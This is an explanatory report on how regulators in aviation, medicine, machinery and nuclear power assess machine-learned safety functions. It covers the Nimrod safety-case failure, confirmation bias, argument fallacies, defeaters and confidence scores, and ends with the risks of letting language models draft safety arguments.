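One of EASA's objectives asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model can be on new inputs than on the examples already measured. For a model chosen from N possible models, a standard bound is:

true error ≤ error on n examples + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

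The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The following illustrative calculation is not EASA's. The small collision-avoidance networks described earlier have about 13,000 parameters. If each parameter can take 256 values, ln N is about 72,000. With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the true error could be as much as 19 percentage points above the training error, a margin too wide to be useful in a safety case. If the developer instead tests the finished network on 10,000 new examples, N is 1 and the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. Independent test data are therefore much more useful here than this kind of theory. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to meet its learning-assurance objectives.

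### What EASA accepts and refuses

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially refuse learned functions at assurance levels A and B. It will consider only functions trained by supervised learning before they go into service. A developer can't get a lower assurance level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

While EASA writes permanent rules, it sets special conditions for individual projects. According to its AI roadmap, it already applies its guidance to certification projects this way. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September 2026 account lists guidance, research and rule proposals,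 but no approved product.

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for EASA levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which people write the rules | Published on 3 June 2026; comments were due by 12 August |
| EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for levels 1 and 2 | Published on 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation |
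| EASA's second rule proposal | Applies those specifications to each branch of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing learned functions | Still in development in June 2026 |

EASA's concept papers are guidance, so a company may propose another way to satisfy the agency. The rule proposals would lead to firmer requirements. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the first proposal covers unsupervised as well as supervised learning, going further than EASA's initial position. Ryan (2026) reported in September that the industry was still waiting for EASA's response to its comments (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, so most of the remaining work is to turn this guidance into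 rules.

### The FAA begins with a product

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence is needed for anything its existing rules do not cover, and records the agreement in an issue paper. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" functions, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" functions, which keep changing. The FAA will approve only learned functions at first.

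Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one agreement between Collins Aerospace and the FAA, for a function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is at assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. The two then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance.

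The agreement is an advance, but it offers little guidance on certifying a stop-sign detector. Engineers can presumably use the conventional algorithm to calculate the correct altitude for as many test cases as they want, but no program can supply the correct answer for every photograph of a road. The FAA also agreed to a method for showing compliance, not to a finished product. One of the three people who describe the case, Cofer, works for Collins, so an account from the FAA would also be useful.

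### One standard for both authorities?

Aircraft makers want to follow one standard for both authorities, as they do with DO-178C for ordinary software. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are drafting ED-324/ARP6983 for this purpose. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, although EUROCAE's working group page gave a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development.

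The first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Even for C and D, the FAA worries that the draft is mostly about how developers build a model and contains too little about the finished model. The FAA wants requirements for the model's own properties, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small input changes, and its behaviour outside the operating domain.

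The FAA has a good reason to insist on this, but neither good records nor good test results are enough alone, as in a company's own release review. Until the authorities settle the matter, a company that wants approval in both the United States and Europe should probably plan to supply both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicating the whole certification could make some useful functions too expensive to build.

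### A medical device that works without a doctor

Medical regulators have gone further than aviation authorities. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

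IDx-DR had no predecessor, so the company that makes it could not use the 510(k) route, which compares a device with one already on sale. The company used the De Novo route instead, under which the FDA judges a new kind of device and sets requirements for later ones like it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the main evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Abràmoff founded the company.

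The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, at ten American primary-care sites. The company stopped changing the software before the trial began. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider photographs and scans of the same eyes, and experts at an independent centre graded these without seeing the software's answers.

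This design avoids several weaknesses in the sepsis evaluations described earlier. The correct answers came from better images than the software received, and did not depend on whether a doctor already suspected disease. The trial also tested the whole procedure, with an inexperienced operator using the camera. The FDA used these results, which are for disease that is more than mild.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
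|---|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software did not refer the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The software found 87.4% of the patients with disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5% of those without it (its specificity). Both results exceeded the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to about 82%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below 85%.

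The table leaves out 33 people whose photographs were too poor for the software to give an answer. A clinic would have to refer them to a specialist, which costs money but doesn't leave them undiagnosed. The 25 missed patients are more worrying, because the software would have told them to come back in a year.

A clinic's results also depend on how common the disease is. In the trial, 24% of the patients had it. In a clinic where 10% have it, the same software would correctly refer about 87 of every 1,000 patients, miss 13 and refer about 94 unnecessarily. More than half of its referrals would be false alarms, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

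The FDA authorised the device only for adults, one camera model and one disease. It does not test for glaucoma, so a patient who passes the test may still need an eye examination. These limits closely match what the trial tested.

### What followed the first device

The FDA's requirements for later devices of this type include clinical testing in the expected conditions of use and confidence intervals for every measure of performance. A company with several images from one patient cannot treat them as independent without a justification. Treating them as independent raises the same problem as counting neighbouring video frames of a stop sign as separate trials. Competing products, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, reached the American market in 2020 and 2022 through the 510(k) route.

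Accuracy trials do not show whether more patients get the care they need. To study one part of that question, Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to a test with the software during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 2024). Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second.

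Some of that difference is almost automatic, because the first group had the test while they were already at the clinic. Testing people during a visit is also the device's main practical advantage. The trial did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight, which would take many more patients and several years.

The FDA may allow software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist onto the market on the basis of stored images, without a trial like IDx-DR's. A device that makes the decision alone needs stronger evidence, because no clinician is there to notice a mistake. In a draft guidance of January 2025, the agency asked companies to explain where their data came from, how they kept test data separate and how performance varied between groups of patients.

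### Notified bodies at work

In the EU, a notified body, rather than a central agency, reviews most medical devices that need outside review. A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state. It examines the manufacturer's documents and audits its quality management system. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment nearly always needs this review. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation and keep collecting clinical data after the device goes on sale.

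Notified bodies have accepted highly autonomous devices. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds no abnormality. Notified bodies are much more reluctant to accept models that learn during use. A questionnaire from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, says such models are not certifiable unless the manufacturer ensures they stay within the range it validated.

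The manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays for the review, so a strict notified body may lose customers. Announced inspections can also miss fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. PIP knew when inspections were coming and hid the silicone beforehand. The later Medical Device Regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. For a learned function, an auditor could do a similar surprise check by taking the model file from a device in use and comparing it with the version the notified body reviewed.

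### Machinery: the safety component that learns

The EU's Machinery Regulation will bring a similar system to factories from 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers can check their own machines, but a notified body must assess safety components whose "self-evolving" behaviour comes from machine learning. An example might be a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand nearby.

Locherer and colleagues describe three routes. The notified body can examine a sample of the product and its documents, after which the manufacturer checks its own production, or it can assess the quality management system that governs design and production, or it can examine each individual machine. Checks on production are useful for brakes and switches, which can vary from one unit to the next. Every copy of a model file is identical, so the safety of the camera system's learned part depends almost entirely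 on its design.

The law does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover any model produced by machine learning, or only one that keeps learning after installation. On the narrower reading, a manufacturer could argue that a fixed network doesn't need a notified body, even if a mistake could cause an operator to lose a hand.

A learned function can also easily pass a standard test without being reliable in use. An assessor might test whether a protective sensor detects a black cylinder. A conventional sensor that reliably detects the cylinder will probably detect an arm of similar size and darkness, but a network could learn to recognise the cylinder itself and still miss an arm in a patterned sleeve.

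Locherer and colleagues found no concrete, systematic method that notified bodies accept for assessing such components. They also report concern that too few notified bodies may have the right expertise. Manufacturers are therefore legally required to obtain an outside assessment, but they don't know in detail how to pass it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act places duties on the providers of high-risk systems. These include safety components that already need a notified body under certain product laws, and uses that the Act lists itself, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider needs a quality management system, as the section on internal reviews explained, and must also do the following:

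- manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse
- control the quality and suitability of its training and test data
- test the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand
- keep a technical file that describes the current version, its limits and later changes
- design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale

For most uses on the Act's own list, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, the provider checks its own compliance. A neural network that helps control a city's gas supply can therefore pass with a self-check, while a camera on a single press must be assessed by a notified body. This difference comes from older product laws, not from how much harm a failure could cause.

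For safety components in machinery, Locherer and colleagues describe a combined assessment, in which the notified body applies the Machinery Regulation's procedure and parts of the AI Act's. The notified body can access the data sets, ask for more evidence or tests, and in some cases examine the model. If the data are inadequate, the provider may have to retrain the model. This would help with the supplier problem described earlier, because the notified body could see training data that a supplier refuses to show its customer.

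The combined procedure is Locherer and colleagues' interpretation of the two laws as they stood before the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, so a manufacturer should check each step against the amended text. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, also postponed the duties. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system, according to a Council of the EU document from the negotiations. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under other EU laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Machinery Regulation will therefore require outside assessment of learned safety components for at least 18 months before the AI Act's duties for products begin.

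The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through EASA's rules, which must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA presents its first rule proposal as its response to those requirements.

### The efficient assurance argument

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act requires a safety case, but Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for the sensor maker ifm electronic, propose one. They call it an efficient assurance argument, an idea they adapted from work on ordinary software. "Efficient" means that an assessor can judge whether the risk is tolerable without repeating the manufacturer's tests.

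The table applies its four characteristics to an invented safety camera on a press.

| Characteristic | What the manufacturer would do |
|---|---|
| The argument guides development, and the team reuses proven tools and methods. | Write the claims before training starts, and use a software library that earlier projects have already qualified. |
| Claims are precise. | Replace "the camera detects hands" with a limit on how many frames in a row it may miss a hand within 50 cm of the press. |
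| Others can check the models and assumptions. | Choose a small, well-understood network and state the lighting, gloves and camera position it assumes. |
| The reasoning and evidence are rigorous. | Show how the limit on missed frames follows from the time the press needs to stop, then test that limit. |

Suppose the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop and a hand 50 cm away moves towards it at 2 metres a second. The hand arrives after 0.25 seconds, which leaves 0.05 seconds for detection. A camera that takes 100 frames a second captures five frames in that time. If the model misses all five, the press will not stop before the hand arrives, even if the electronics react instantly. An assessor can check this calculation in a few minutes and then concentrate on the test data.

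Locherer and colleagues compare these characteristics with the legal duties and find a large overlap. The company could use the same risk analysis, test results and monitoring data in both the argument and the technical file, so it would not have to prepare them twice. They conclude that the argument is the "missing link" between AI development and certification.

The comparison shows only that a good safety argument could hold much of the material a notified body needs. Locherer and colleagues do not report that a notified body has used one to reach a decision. They acknowledge that small companies may struggle to pay for qualified tools, and that a factory may be unable or unwilling to let its supplier monitor and update a machine for years. Their catalogue of models that work well for particular tasks would save time, but a network that detects people reliably in a warehouse may do badly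 beside a press, where it has to find a gloved hand against moving metal.

Their most useful suggestion for assessors may be a hidden test set. The authority would write a specification and collect representative data that manufacturers never see, so a model could not learn the test in advance. This would address the black cylinder problem. The authority would have to replace images whenever it explained a failure to a manufacturer, and someone would have to pay to collect data from many kinds of machine.

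### Nuclear plants: can the benefit justify the risk?

In Britain, the holder of a nuclear site licence makes the safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges it. In March 2026, ONR published a report on AI by the consultancy Adelard. The report is advice and does not set ONR's policy. Adelard considers it currently infeasible to make an AI component as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications.

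The usual British argument for computer-based safety systems combines production excellence, introduced earlier, with independent confidence-building measures, in which assessors thoroughly examine the system themselves. Adelard expects both to apply to AI but finds problems with each.

Production excellence depends on accepted good practice, but AI methods change so quickly that any list of it may soon be out of date. Part of good practice is finding and removing faults, but retraining a network to fix one mistake can introduce others, so engineers have to repeat all the tests each time.

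Independent assessors face a similar limit. They can analyse the ordinary code that runs a network, for example to prove that it will not crash, but they can often run only black-box tests on the trained model. Adelard considers such tests very unlikely to give enough confidence for inputs such as images.

Adelard does not conclude that nuclear sites should ban AI. The law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and an imperfect component may reduce the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers enter a radioactive store once a year to look for corroded drums and miss 1 in 50. A robot with a learned detector misses 1 in 20 on each visit, but it can go in every week without exposing anyone to radiation. The robot would probably find most corroded drums much sooner. It might also miss the same badly lit drum every week, so the licence holder could keep occasional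 human inspections of the places the robot sees poorly. A real case would need measurements of both risks, and the remaining risk would still have to be tolerable.

This kind of argument has to cover the people and equipment around the model. Adelard warns that adding a human supervisor does not help unless that person can recognise a failure and bring the system to a safe state in time. Otherwise the supervisor may become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of preventing. Designers can sometimes make the system err in the safer direction, such as by having a face-recognition lock refuse entry when it is unsure, but they still have to consider what happens if the lock refuses a firefighter.

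Many proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where engineers may be able to check the output before they act on it. Adelard recommends research to write a set of principles for AI, turn them into claims and find out where the evidence is hardest to obtain. Until that research is done, each licence holder has to build much of the argument itself.

### How the sectors compare

The sectors differ most in how much evidence they take from the finished product, and much less in how they treat learning after approval. The American plans for agreed changes let a company retrain a medical device within fixed limits, and the AI Act also allows changes that the provider described in advance. None of these authorities has shown that it would accept a critical function that changes freely while in use.

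| Sector | Argument | Test evidence | Outside review | Learning after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Learning assurance linked to the aircraft's safety assessment; EASA initially refuses levels A and B | Independent test data, robustness tests and checks on the aircraft's computer | EASA or the FAA, before use | Fixed models only at first; a new platform or version needs a fresh look at the evidence |
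| Medical devices | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use and group of patients | From stored images to a prospective trial, depending on the device's role | The FDA, or a notified body in the EU | In the US, changes within an authorised plan; in the EU, notified bodies resist learning in use unless it stays within validated limits |
| Machinery in the EU | The technical file shows that the machine meets safety requirements; a safety case is optional | Tests of the safety function, but no generally accepted method for learned components | A notified body, for learned safety components | The law anticipates "self-evolving" components but does not define them |
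| Nuclear plants in Britain | A safety case based on ALARP, production excellence and independent checks | Tests of the model and evidence about the people and systems around it | ONR, with independent assessment for the licence holder | Adelard considers continuous learning infeasible to justify in most cases |

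## Why might a reviewer distrust the argument itself?

The people who write a safety case usually want the product to go into use, and they choose which hazards, claims and evidence to discuss. A reviewer can confirm every test result and still miss a hazard that the writers overlooked or explained away.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed onto a hot pipe low in the fuselage, where the crew could not reach the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

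BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Review's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how all three failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the hazard that proved fatal was open and unclassified. The ministry's team later rated that hazard tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

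The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of the errors.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area. | The area had neither. |
| The hot pipe is in use only while the engines start. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others. |
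| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | By 2006, the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight. |

The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod could have corrected these statements, but very few of them knew that the safety case existed. Those who wrote it widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A developer whose previous stop-sign detector has covered a million miles without trouble could easily make the same mistake.

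Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that military safety cases had led to "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". He still called safety cases invaluable when used properly. His Review recommended keeping them but making them shorter, writing them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and renaming them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

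The problem persisted for some time after the reforms. According to its manual, the Authority commissioned research, which reported in 2016, partly because safety cases were too often just collections of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claims.

### Does arguing for safety make people see it?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued since at least 2011 that careless work alone does not explain the problems with safety cases. Her best-known criticism, in papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she identifies are similar to those Haddon-Cave identified.

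Suppose the detector misses a sign half covered by a poster. An engineer who has to show that the detector is safe may decide that such a sign lies outside the operating domain and remove the image from the test, while an engineer who has to find out how the detector could cause a crash would look for more partly covered signs. Both could be honest and defend their decision in writing.

Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Reviewers may share this bias. If they begin with the developer's argument, they may check only the hazards it discusses.

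Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, asked on the System Safety mailing list why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the assessors of civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it too (Ladkin, 2014). *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on the same list, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to authorities that require safety cases. It reports seeing no systematic bias among the assessors. These are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements, and both kinds of assessor could be biased without anyone having noticed.

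Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the objections that assume developers write a safety case only at the end of a project, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. This concession is significant because Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, has good reason to defend the method.

Both sides cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments instead of making the system safe. Haddon-Cave, however, concluded that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and the regulations required a safety case only from 2002, so the bad safety case did not create the hazard. But it wrongly claimed there was a fire suppression system, which gave its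 readers a reason to stop worrying about fire.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that major accidents stopped recurring in the North Sea oil industry after safety cases became compulsory there. This is a before-and-after comparison, like the fall in notifiable accidents that Rushby reports, and the industry changed in other ways after Piper Alpha. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities have not been shown to be effective or worth their cost either. That is a fair objection to singling out safety cases for criticism, but it doesn't give an authority a reason to require one.

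### Fallacies in real safety cases

A reviewer can also look for faults in the reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested how common such faults are. Two of them independently read three published safety cases and marked every step they considered fallacious, then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list |
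|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, the argument contained four reasons to believe that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one concerned validity, and the other three were that various parts of the training had been specified. A developer would make the same mistake by citing the existence of a test plan for SR1 as evidence that the detector meets SR1.

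The argument in the airspace case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. It left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions, an omission both reviewers noticed. The same mistake is easy to make with a learned function, since a car with a good detector and good brakes can still stop too late.

The reviewers often disagreed. In the first case, only four of the 29 fallacies were on both lists, and all four were of the same type. Reviewer A had stopped marking that type after the first few, which explains some of the difference. But among the other types, Reviewer A found ten fallacies and Reviewer B found three, with none in common. An authority that assigns one person to read a safety argument should expect that person to miss many of the fallacies in it.

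These counts do not show that the systems were dangerous. The reviewers, who were not experts in air traffic or geology, judged the form of the arguments and chose three cases that non-experts could follow. Both air traffic cases were also preliminary.

Greenwell and colleagues used the results to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers. They left out wishful thinking because an author is very unlikely to write it down in the argument. The belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway was an assumption of this kind, so a reviewer could have checked the argument against the whole list and still missed its most important flaw.

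### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that the argument fails to support the claim, though the claim may still be true. Their Adelard templates include lists of possible defeaters.

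In a small invented argument, the claim is that a stop-sign detector misses at most 1 sign in 200 on town roads in daylight. The evidence is an independent test in which the detector found all 598 signs, the number needed for 95% confidence if the test allows no misses.

| Objection | Kind | What the developer does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a pilot fleet, the detector missed 9 signs in 1,000 approaches. | Rebutting | Finds that 7 of the misses came from cars whose cameras a garage had tilted. The other cars missed 2 in 950. | Answered, if the case adds a claim that every car checks its camera angle |
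| The labellers may have overlooked signs behind branches, so nobody would have counted those misses. | Undercutting the evidence | Compares the images with the council's list of signs and finds four without labels. The detector missed one of them. | Upheld. The test allowed no misses, so the developer needs a new one. |
| All the filming took place in summer, when the sun is high. | Undercutting the step from evidence to claim | Spreads the new test over a whole year. | Open until the test is complete |
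| People may cover signs in ways that nobody has filmed. | Undercutting the step from evidence to claim | Cannot rule this out. Records late detections in use and sets a number that would trigger a review. | Accepted as remaining doubt by a named engineer |

The second objection shows why the exercise is useful. The test report was accurate about the labelled signs, so a reviewer who checked only the report would have accepted it.

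An answer to a defeater can have defeaters of its own. For example, the camera check might not detect a small tilt. Each answer adds claims and evidence to the safety case, which could grow as long as the documents Haddon-Cave criticised. It is sensible to pursue an objection only as far as it could change the decision to release the car.

The choice of objections matters more than the notation. An author who writes both the argument and the defeaters may choose defeaters that are easy to answer, and the completed table will look more convincing than an argument with no table. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a counter-case, a separate argument that the claim is false. Somebody other than the author should write it. Bloomfield and colleagues also collected defeaters at their workshops with outside experts. A reviewer without a workshop can start from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in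 Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025).

### Assurance 2.0 and the doubt that remains

The Adelard templates follow Assurance 2.0, an approach Bloomfield developed with Rushby. It tries to deal separately with bad reasoning and with mistaken beliefs about the system. Authors have to justify every step with a side claim, as described earlier. This should prevent many of the faults that Greenwell and colleagues found. For example, an author would have to explain why a specified training course is valid. Defeaters are meant to catch mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that fire suppression exists when it does not.

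In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) says that a safety argument is finished only when it is indefeasible. This means the people who wrote it have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment.

Engineers may come close to this standard for the small collision-avoidance networks described earlier, but not for a camera on a public road. Nobody can list everything that might cover, imitate or light a stop sign, and one photograph of a new kind of obstruction could change the assessment. Collecting more data before release would settle the doubt about winter light in the example, but it could not settle the doubt about coverings that do not exist yet.

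If developers cannot remove a doubt, they have to state it in the safety case, where the person who accepts the risk can see it. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York made a similar point about military equipment, and Haddon-Cave agreed with them. They thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should identify where more work is needed. For the stop-sign detector, a useful statement would specify the kinds of covering tested, what the car does if it misses a covered sign, and how many late detections would make the company withdraw the function.

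A developer could use a statement that some uncertainty remains as an excuse, since it is true of every product and easy to write. A reviewer can test whether the uncertainty is really irreducible by asking what would reduce it. If more data would, such as six weeks of filming in winter, the developer should collect it.

### Can a number express the confidence?

A decision-maker faced with forty claims and a dozen remaining doubts may want a single figure for how far to trust the argument. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one, and most start from an expert's confidence in each piece of evidence and combine those values into a figure for the top claim.

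The following calculation is an invented illustration and does not represent any particular published technique. Suppose the claim about the detector rests on ten smaller claims, and all ten have to be true. The reviewer has a confidence of 0.99 in nine of them but only 0.10 in the tenth, that no test image was also used in training. If the method takes the average, the result is:

(9 × 0.99 + 0.10) / 10 ≈ 0.90

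A confidence of 90% is absurd, because the test results are probably worthless. Multiplying the values gives a more sensible answer, about 0.09. But multiplication can also lower the calculated confidence when the developer explains the argument in more detail, even if the detector and the evidence stay the same. With ten claims at 0.95 each, the product is about 0.60. If the developer splits each claim into two for clarity, and the reviewer again gives each one 0.95, the product falls to about 0.36.

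Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the claims are independent, which nobody has checked. If all ten claims depend on the same test team, they may well be true or false together. With 0.95 for each, multiplying gives about 0.60, but the probability that all ten are true could be anything from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how they are related.

Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) shows that the published methods can give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would be trustworthy when used by practising safety engineers. Proponents usually offered one example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway appear to have studied the methods closely, since an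 earlier version of the paper, published by NASA in 2016, thanks three researchers in the field for help in understanding and replicating their work.

A plausible example is weak evidence that the method works, because its author already knows roughly what the answer should be. A better test would be to apply the method to old safety cases without revealing which systems later had accidents, then check whether those systems received lower scores.

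The Adelard templates, published four years after that criticism, allow numerical estimates of confidence but do not require them. An author can start with the confidence from a statistical test, then reduce it to account for doubts about the test's assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues call the rules for doing this "very much a research topic". They expect that in many situations people will judge whether the remaining doubts are significant and describe the confidence as "adequate". This avoids false precision but does not answer Graydon and Holloway's criticism, since nobody has shown that such judgements are reliable either. Newer methods, including the subjective-logic method for updating confidence while a car drives, also still need evidence that they are reliable.

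Numbers are more useful for some parts of an argument than for the whole. The miss rate in a test of 947 signs has a clear meaning, and another team can repeat the test. A reviewer could vary the confidence values to see which doubt changes the result most, then investigate it first. The figure for the top claim should not determine whether the car goes on sale.

### Arguments drafted by language models

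Writing a safety argument takes skilled people a long time, so companies have a reason to let a language model draft it. Moghaddam (2026) notes in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* that researchers have already prompted GPT-4 to write safety cases in GSN and tried using language models to fill in argument patterns. These models can produce plausible statements that have no support, and Moghaddam proposes a way to keep them out of the finished argument.

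In this design, a program retrieves relevant documents from an approved collection. The language model then drafts claims in a fixed format and must cite a document for each. A rule-based program checks the draft and rejects any claim without evidence, unless the draft labels it as an assumption for a person to approve. It also checks that the documents come from permitted sources, that no required step is missing, that claims do not directly contradict each other, and that the model and instructions used to produce the text are recorded. If the draft fails, the system reports why, and the model or a person repairs it.

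Moghaddam supports the proposal with worked examples and with guarantees that follow from the rules, not with a measured error rate. The guarantees are limited because the checking program can establish that a claim cites an approved document, but not that the document supports the claim. All four reasons in the flight-training argument could have passed this check, although three were irrelevant. A model could also cite a genuine test report on motorway images to support a claim about town roads.

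Fluent writing can make this kind of fault harder to find. When engineers write an argument themselves, a vague sentence or a missing number often reveals a weak point, so the reviewer knows where to start asking questions. A language model can write just as smoothly about a poorly supported claim as about a well-supported one. Kelly had warned years earlier about safety cases that parade superficially compelling detail, and about diagrams that give people a warm sense of overconfidence. A model can produce both in minutes, while Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, describe reviewing as manual work that needs expensive expertise.

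A team that accepts a model's draft of the argument after light editing may also be unable to answer an assessor who asks why a missed sign at 40 metres is tolerable. Haddon-Cave described a similar problem in the ministry's Nimrod team, which he wrote had "outsourced its thinking" to its contractors.

Language models may be safer to use for criticizing a safety argument than for writing one. If a model suggests twenty defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and fifteen are nonsense, an engineer spends an hour or two rejecting them, but one of the other five may identify a hazard the team had missed. The list may still be incomplete, because a model may miss the same things as the team.

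Companies that want a model to write the safety argument could first plant known faults in several arguments, some written by engineers and some by the model, and count how many their reviewers find in each. Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar trial to find out whether their list of fallacies helps reviewers. If reviewers found eight of ten planted faults in the engineers' arguments but only four of ten in the model's, the time saved in writing would not justify the extra missed faults.
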